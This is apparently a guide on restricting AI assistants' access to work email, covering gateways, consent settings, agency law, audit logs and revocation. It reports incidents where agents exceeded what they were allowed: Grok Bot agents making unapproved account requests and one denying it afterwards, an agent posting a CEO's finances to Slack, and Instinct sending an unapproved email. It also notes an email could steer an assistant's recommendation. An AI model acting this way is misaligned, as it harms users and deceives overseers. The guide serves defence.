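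Maya therefore relies on rules for recipients, approvals and expiry times. She could add a judge that warns her on the approval page when a draft contains a bank account number or text from another client's thread. A mistake by the judge would then take a few seconds of her time, but it wouldn't block an email or send an unwanted one.

### Rules for every task

A common objection to narrow permissions is that nobody can write them for every task. El Helou and colleagues note that even a modest number of scopes produces an enormous number of combinations. For example, the 24 tools in Claude's Gmail connector allow 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, selections, not counting limits on recipients or dates.

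With systems such as Progent and PAuth, software can write the few rules each task needs, so no one has to list all the combinations in advance. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, the translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, and each service involved has to pay for its own translation. At 20 tasks a day over 250 working days, that is $10 to $190 per service a year, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

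Generated rules can also be narrow without preventing agents from finishing their work. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to set permissions for a main agent's subagents. In one example involving a disputed boundary, one subagent reads satellite images, another checks survey data and a third interprets the legal description. The trained model gave each subagent fewer tools and a smaller part of the workspace than the untrained model did, and they still completed the task. A single example can't establish how often this works.

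Checking that the generated rules are right is harder. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes turning the user's words into structured permissions that software can enforce and people can review, with a record of each version. Maya could then read "may email: Tom; until: 6 pm" before work starts. But reviewing these rules for each of 20 tasks a day would soon become as tiring as answering approval prompts.

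These systems therefore address the objection well on cost but less well on accuracy. The objection matters little for Maya's morning summary, which needs the same rules every day, but more for an assistant that books travel, pays invoices and answers clients in the same afternoon.

### What a gateway can't prevent

A gateway can't protect the account if the assistant can reach it another way. Shi and colleagues accept this limit for the proxy version of Progent, which can't control tools built into the agent itself. Maya's assistant could bypass the gateway through a forgotten mail connector, a terminal with gog installed or a browser logged in to Gmail. If that browser could also open the approval page, the assistant could approve its own emails. Maya therefore keeps the page on her phone and signs out of Gmail in every browser the assistant can use.

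The gateway becomes a valuable target, because whoever controls it can use the token. For services that don't adopt PAuth, Sharma and colleagues say an organisation can run a proxy that holds the OAuth tokens, but they also concede that security then depends on the proxy.

Checks on single calls can also miss harm that builds up over several. Each of 50 emails to approved clients may pass, although Maya would never want 50 to go out in an hour. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limits on such totals among the field's main unsolved problems. A simple cap on emails per hour is easy to add to Maya's gateway. Detecting when several harmless answers together reveal a secret is much harder. In four of the final answers in Millstone and colleagues' tests, the agent gave an exact protected value that it had never received but had reconstructed from other information. In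 another run, the agent learned something about hidden records from the number of results.

No rule can determine whether a permitted message is a good idea. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) separates two questions that developers often combine under the word "verified": whether an action follows the rules, and whether it does what the user wanted. Maya's gateway can check only the first, which has a definite answer. Developers can only estimate the second, because nobody can observe the user's intention directly, and later feedback mostly shows what the user was willing to accept.

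An attacker can also exploit the same limit. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade an agent to prefer one legitimate option over another, such as the attacker's hotel. An email could similarly persuade Maya's assistant to recommend one supplier in its summary without any call breaking the rules.

A correct refusal can cause harm too. Bhatia and Neuman describe an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat and then passes the application to the letting agency's agent. That agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification, a security monitor stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided to accept the request. Bhatia and Neuman propose that the permission include a way to undo or compensate for an action.

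An email has no such remedy, so Maya's gateway has to report its refusals promptly. If an approval expires while she is in a meeting, she gets a message on her phone with the unsent reply to Tom. Otherwise she might assume that he had received it.

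## Who may connect an assistant, who answers for it, and how to cut it off

Maya's gateway and approval settings protect a work account, so the decision to connect an assistant to it isn't hers alone. Her employer can decide which apps may access the account, and may have to honour commitments an assistant makes when writing from it.

### What one click grants

When an employee connects an assistant, Google or Microsoft shows a consent screen. If the employee clicks "Allow", the assistant's maker gets a token for that person's mail, and the IT department doesn't have to be involved. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, a technology consultant's guide (Heaton, 2026), lists three other ways an assistant can get access: saved passwords, long-lived access keys, and programs that run on the employee's own laptop. The administrator controls below apply only to access granted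 through the consent screen.

Google Workspace lets users connect any third-party app by default. Administrators can change that default and give each app one of four settings.

| Setting | Data the app can request |
|---|---|
| Trusted | All Google services, including those the administrator has restricted |
| Specific Google data | Only the scopes that the administrator lists |
| Limited | Only services that the administrator hasn't restricted |
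| Blocked | None |

If Claude's connectors don't work in a company, Anthropic advises the administrator to set Claude to "Trusted". That is the simplest fix, but it lets the app request access to more than mail and calendar. "Specific Google data" is narrower, but its list of allowed scopes has to include those for signing in, and a connector may fail if a scope it uses is missing.

Administrators can also restrict Gmail's high-risk scopes for all apps they haven't approved. Google lists nine such scopes, including `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.metadata` and `gmail.send`. Because the switch restricts them all together, administrators can allow reading while blocking sending only through the list for an individual app.

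Maya's gateway counts as an internal app because her company built it. Her administrator leaves off the checkbox for trusting all internal apps, because it would also cover future ones, however hastily written. He allows the gateway only `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.compose` and the sign-in scopes. Google applies this decision to a whole organisational unit, so he creates one that contains only Maya to prevent her colleagues from connecting the gateway too.

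### Microsoft's default blocks reading but not sending

Sources disagree about whether employees can connect an app to Microsoft 365 mail by themselves. Heaton wrote in November 2026 that nothing stops them in most set-ups, and quoted Microsoft's page on user consent, which says that by default users can give an app access to their mailbox. But a newer Microsoft page describes a policy, now the default for new organisations, under which users can't approve apps that read mail, calendars or Teams chats. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) announced the change for late October and November 2025. Heaton is probably still right about organisations that chose a more permissive setting, and administrators have to check which setting their organisation uses.

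Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* has a table of the 36 permissions that users can't grant themselves under the policy, and `Mail.Send` isn't among them. The related permission `Mail.Send.Shared`, which also covers sending on behalf of others, doesn't require an administrator's consent when an app acts for a signed-in user, according to its reference page. Under Microsoft's default, an employee apparently can't let an assistant read her inbox but can let it email her clients. Anyone worried about assistants sending email has to add the sending permissions to the blocked list in a custom policy.

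A custom policy consists of conditions that a request must meet and conditions that rule it out. If several policies apply to a user, one approval is enough. Let I(p) be the requests that policy p includes and E(p) those that it excludes. A user can then consent to request r if

r ∈ I(p) \ E(p) for at least one policy p.

Adding a stricter policy therefore changes nothing while a looser one still applies. The administrator has to replace the loose one.

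Employees who can't consent themselves can send a request, which Microsoft emails to reviewers the organisation has named. Administrators can set how many days the request stays valid. The reviewer may not be able to approve only some of the permissions. According to OpenAI, when an administrator approves ChatGPT's Microsoft apps, the final screen in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, offers only "Accept" and "Cancel" for the whole set. To leave out a permission, someone first has to switch off the ChatGPT actions that need it.

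Google and Microsoft also differ in what happens to assistants that are already connected. If an administrator restricts a service in Google Workspace, Google revokes the tokens of apps he hasn't marked as trusted, and those apps stop working. In Microsoft Entra, new consent settings affect only future requests, so an assistant that an employee connected in the summer of 2025 can still read her mail even if the current settings would block a new request. Entra administrators therefore have to review old grants separately. Workspace administrators should review them before restricting a service, or they may cut off a tool that a team relies on.

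Recommendations differ on how strict to be. Maester, a tool that tests Microsoft security settings, lists two. Microsoft would let users approve selected permissions for apps from verified publishers, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA would let only administrators approve third-party apps. Heaton prefers Microsoft's approach and warns that people who are blocked completely forward work mail to private accounts. He gives no figures for this, but none of the controls described here apply to a forwarded copy, so a company that blocks assistants should at least answer approval requests quickly.

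Approving an app doesn't determine which account with the vendor receives the data, so an employee could connect her work mail to her private ChatGPT account. OpenAI can block such connections for a company's email domain, but only for Enterprise customers who ask its support team, and existing connections stay in place. A separate setting limits which email domains members can connect in the company's own workspace. If its list is empty, all domains are allowed.

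### How Shane Mac's balances reached Slack

In October 2026, Shane Mac, chief executive of the software company XMTP Labs, learned from an employee that his personal finances were in the company's Slack. He used several agents from Grok Bot, an assistant made by SpaceXAI. One, "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts. Another, "Chief of Staff", had access to the company's Slack, according to Mint.

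Business Insider published Mac's account, which Heaton retells. Mac wanted a monthly report that only he would see, posted in his agents' group chat, "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report to a Slack channel called "Exec-team". The report showed his balance, savings and largest expenses. His head of product assumed he had meant to post the company's balance.

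The reports differ on how the text reached Slack. Heaton says all of Mac's agents shared the same underlying connections. Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack* reports that the finance agent had no access to Slack but could talk to the agent that did. It also reports that other executives could see the post for about two hours. Mac wrote that the agent had handled an ambiguous instruction badly, and the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

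Both versions have the same consequence for permissions. If agent a can use or instruct agent b, everything permitted to b is within a's reach. Let R(a) be the set that contains a and every agent it can reach, directly or through others. Its real permitted actions are then

P*(a) = the union of P(b) over all agents b in R(a).

For Mac's finance agent, P* included posting in Slack. The bank's read-only limit held throughout, since no money moved, but it didn't restrict where the agent could post the balances. Clearer channel names might have prevented this mistake, but separate connections would have prevented it whatever the channels were called.

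A connection should belong to one assistant and one purpose. A second purpose should get its own connection, even if the same person owns both connections and the first token would work for the second purpose. The drawback is that connections multiply, and people forget what they have connected.

Maya finds the same weakness in her set-up. Her morning summary and reply sessions use different tools, but both run in one Claude account, where a switch in each chat turns connectors on and off. If she forgets to set the switch, the morning session can create events with guests. She moves the summary to a second account and has her colleague issue a separate gateway key for each purpose.

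### A one-page delegation record

A delegation record lists who owns a connection, what it may do and when it ends. Maya's administrator asks for one per purpose. Side by side, her two records look like this:

| | Morning summary | Reply session |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Maya | Maya |
| Purpose | List what needs an answer and draft replies | Send replies and invitations that Maya has approved |
| Accounts | Work Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack | Work Gmail, Google Calendar |
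| Who approved the connection | The company's administrator | The company's administrator |
| Who approves each action | Nobody, because nothing goes out | Maya |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 | 31 January 2027 |

The second part covers the ten actions, with the control that enforces each verdict.

| Action | Morning summary | Reply session | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Allow | Allow | Gateway |
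| Read mail | Allow | Allow | Gateway |
| Read calendar | Allow | Allow | Token |
| Read Slack messages | Allow | Never | Token; no Slack connection in the reply session |
| Write a draft | Allow as a draft | Allow as a draft | Gateway |
| Label mail | Never | Never | Gateway, which has no such tool |
| Send mail | Never | Ask first | Gateway and Maya's phone |
| Post a Slack message | Never | Never | Token; no Slack connection in the reply session |
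| Create an event with guests | Never | Ask first | Token in the morning; the app's prompt in the reply session |
| Delete mail | Never | Never | Gateway, which has no such tool |

The last column shows the administrator where to look first. Only one row depends on an app setting, which Anthropic might change again.

Writing down an expiry date doesn't end an assistant's access. Google's tokens don't expire on a date the user picks, and according to Nango, which sells software for connecting apps, a refresh token lapses only after six months without use. A token that an assistant uses every morning can therefore keep working for years. Maya's gateway enforces the expiry dates for mail by refusing a key after its last day. For Calendar and Slack, she puts a reminder in her diary and disconnects them herself.

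### Can an unauthorised message bind anyone?

Maya's instruction limits what she has agreed to. Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another, and so whether her employer can disown an email that goes beyond that instruction. The rules here are from US law, as summarized in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Other countries' rules may differ.

Actual authority is what an agent reasonably believes the principal (the person it acts for) has granted. It corresponds roughly to D, the authorised actions. Apparent authority is what an outsider reasonably believes the principal has granted, provided the belief traces back to something the principal said or did. A client can see Maya's address, her job title and how she has done business with him before, but not her scopes, so apparent authority is not the same as P, the permitted actions.

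Software isn't an agent in this legal sense; the Restatement treats it as an instrument of the person who uses it. Software can't owe Maya loyalty or pay damages, so she can't shift responsibility to it. This may leave her employer worse off than if a human assistant had overstepped. A client who gets an email from an assistant's own address might ask whether the assistant may agree to a discount, but he has no reason to ask if the email comes from Maya's address.

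Under the US Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an "electronic agent" took part in forming it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (15 U.S.C. § 7001(h)). The Act defines electronic agents to include programs that start an action or respond without a person reviewing it at the time, and an assistant that sends a reply on its own fits that definition well.

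Suppose Maya's assistant accepts a client's request for a discount without asking her. The statute prevents her from arguing that no contract exists because no human read the email. It doesn't specify when the assistant's action is attributable to her, so a court has to apply the general rules. Under those rules, her private instruction probably carries little weight against a client who didn't know about it and reasonably relied on the message.

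| Circumstances | Is the employer likely to be bound? |
|---|---|
| 5% discount; Maya regularly agrees prices by email | Yes, because the client had good reason to believe it |
| 95% discount | No, because the client should have suspected a mistake |
| 5% discount; the client knows that only a director can change prices | No, because Maya herself had no such authority |
| 5% discount; the company learns of it and delivers at that price | Yes, by ratification, meaning that it accepted the deal afterwards |

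These are predictions from general principles, and a court could weigh the facts differently. In the third row, whether an email binds Maya is separate from whether it binds her employer. It can bind the company only if she has, or seems to have, the power to do so.

Unapproved acts of this kind already happen. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) reports that Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, found that Instinct had sent an email for her without checking first. She called the message innocuous but disconnected her email. Mint reports that Instinct booked a restaurant table for Annica Benning on an evening when she had other plans. The restaurant agreed to waive the no-show fee of $50 a head, so the question of whether she owed it didn't have to be settled.

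Maya's gateway makes unauthorised messages much less likely, but she is as responsible for an email she approves as for one she writes herself. If she approves an email on her phone and overlooks that it quotes last year's price, the assistant has acted within its authority and the mistake is hers.

### What the logs can prove

After a disputed email, Maya's employer will want to know whether she or the assistant sent it. The answer depends mainly on how the assistant got access to the account.

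| Way in | What the service's log usually shows | Can it separate the assistant from Maya? |
|---|---|---|
| Token of its own | Maya's account and the app's identity | Yes, but not one chat from another |
| Gateway | Maya's account and the gateway's identity | Only with the gateway's own log |
| Maya's logged-in browser | Maya's account, the browser and the network address | Not reliably |
| Separate account | The assistant's account | Yes |

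Google Workspace's log of app activity records which app received access, the scopes it was granted, and many of the calls it then made. Microsoft's audit records for mail can include an identifier for the app. Neither can show what the user told the assistant to do. An app's details typically appear in Google Workspace's administrator overview 24 to 48 hours after a user authorises it, by which time an assistant could have read the whole mailbox.

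Maya's gateway fills part of this gap. It records the time, key, tool, recipients and decision for each call, and for sent emails it also records the approval and a fingerprint of the text. If the approval matches the email, Maya agreed to send it. Storing a fingerprint avoids keeping a second copy of her correspondence, but anyone checking it needs the original email.

An assistant's own account is not enough to establish what it did. The security company NewCore gave its staff Grok Bot and routed the agents' requests through a gateway it sells. According to Cybernews' *Told four times to stop, Grok tried to open Gmail and Slack*, two agents made 31 requests to work accounts over five days without their owners' approval. One owner had turned down recurring tasks four times in an afternoon. When an employee asked about the activity, the agent denied it and claimed to have been idle overnight.

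Heaton adds that all 31 requests were attempts to read and that none appeared in the agents' chat history. xAI attributed them to a background check-in feature, which is still on by default, though administrators can now switch it off. NewCore stands to gain from such findings, but xAI's explanation confirms that the requests were real. Without the gateway's log, the employees would have had only the agent's denial.

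### Stopping an assistant

The order of these steps matters most in the first few minutes. Maya keeps them on paper because she may not be able to trust what is on her screen.

1. **Halt the process.** She quits the program or shuts down the computer that runs it. Typing "stop" in the chat is not enough, as Summer Yue's failed commands showed. For an assistant that runs on the vendor's servers, shutting the laptop doesn't help either; some of Grok Bot's requests came while the owners' laptops were off. If Maya can't halt it within a minute, she goes straight to the next step.
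2. **Revoke the token.** She opens her Google account's page of connections, selects the app and deletes all its connections. Disconnecting in the assistant's own settings is a useful addition, but the service is the one that has to refuse the next request. For her mail, she removes the gateway's access, because the gateway holds the token. She disconnects Slack separately. According to Google's *How authorized access works*, an administrator can revoke tokens as well, which helps if she can't sign in.
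3. **End browser sessions.** She signs out of every session she doesn't need, changes her password and deletes app passwords. An assistant that used her browser never needed a token, so the second step didn't affect it.
4. **Check what keeps running.** She looks for new filters, forwarding addresses, automatic replies and people with access to the mailbox.
5. **Restore deleted items.** She saves the logs first, then works through the trash, the archive and the calendar.
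6. **Tell recipients.** She writes to everyone who received something wrong, states which part doesn't stand, and asks them not to act on it. If she stays silent after learning of an unauthorised discount, her employer may seem to have accepted it.

Yue could probably have taken the second step, revoking the token, from her phone instead of running to her Mac mini, because Google's connections page works in any browser. Further mail commands would then have failed even if the agent kept issuing them.

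Revocation is faster at Google than at Microsoft. Removing an app from a Google account invalidates all its tokens at once, according to Nango. Waiting for an access token to expire doesn't cut the app off, because the app then uses a longer-lived refresh token to get a new one, as Google explains. Access tokens last 60 minutes by default, according to a member of Google's advertising team in the forum thread *Rest API refresh token. revoked in 1 hour* (2022).

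In Entra, an access token also lasts an hour by default, according to Microsoft, and it may keep working after the assistant's refresh token is removed. In an hour, an assistant making one request per second could make 3,600 more requests. Some software supports continuous access evaluation, in which the service keeps checking whether access is still valid. For that software, Microsoft issues tokens that last up to 28 hours but cuts them off after events such as an administrator's revocation. The cutoff usually takes minutes, though it can take about 15, according to Graslie's *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*.

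*Users Revoke Access* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's emergency instructions, directs the administrator to disable the account and then select "Revoke sessions". That suits a stolen account, but it also locks out the employee, who may need her mailbox to warn clients. If only the assistant is at fault, it is usually better to remove the app's permissions and revoke the sessions without disabling the account. Browser sessions can still last for a while afterward because, as Microsoft notes, most web applications set their own session cookie alongside the one from Entra. Maya's counterpart on Microsoft 365 should therefore sign out of each application too.

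How much she can restore depends on the service and on how soon she looks.

| Deleted item | How long the user can usually restore it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail message | 30 days in the trash | A Workspace administrator has about 25 more days |
| Google Calendar event | About 30 days in the calendar's trash | Lost in most cases |
| Outlook message, work account | Until someone empties Deleted Items, then 14 days by default | Only if the organisation keeps mail for longer |
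| Slack message | Not at all | Only if the company's retention settings kept a copy |

If an assistant empties the trash, the first period ends immediately, so Maya should call her administrator the same day, even if she isn't yet sure anything is missing.

### What the vendor still has

None of the six steps deletes the copies the assistant has already made. Anthropic stores the data that Claude retrieves through its Google connectors with the chat, and the user deletes it by deleting that chat. Disconnecting Gmail alone leaves every morning summary in place. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the connector data itself. But if a user on a consumer plan has allowed training on her chats, Anthropic may train on text she pastes from an email and on Claude's answers that include details from her mail.

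Users' data was harder to delete from Instinct. Besides the inbox summary that Claire Vo received after she had disconnected, The AI Downside reports that the assistant did not delete Peter Yang's stored Gmail records until its developers added a deletion tool, after public complaints. Its terms in August also included a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store and modify users' material, including for training. The November privacy policy is more restrictive about Google data, but a user who left in the summer can't assume that anyone has since deleted the stored copies of her data.

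Maya adds a last line to both delegation records, naming where the copies are and how to delete them. The morning summary's copies are the chats in her second Claude account, which she clears at the end of each month. She also checks that training on her chats is off. The drafts stay in Gmail, where her employer's rules on keeping mail apply.
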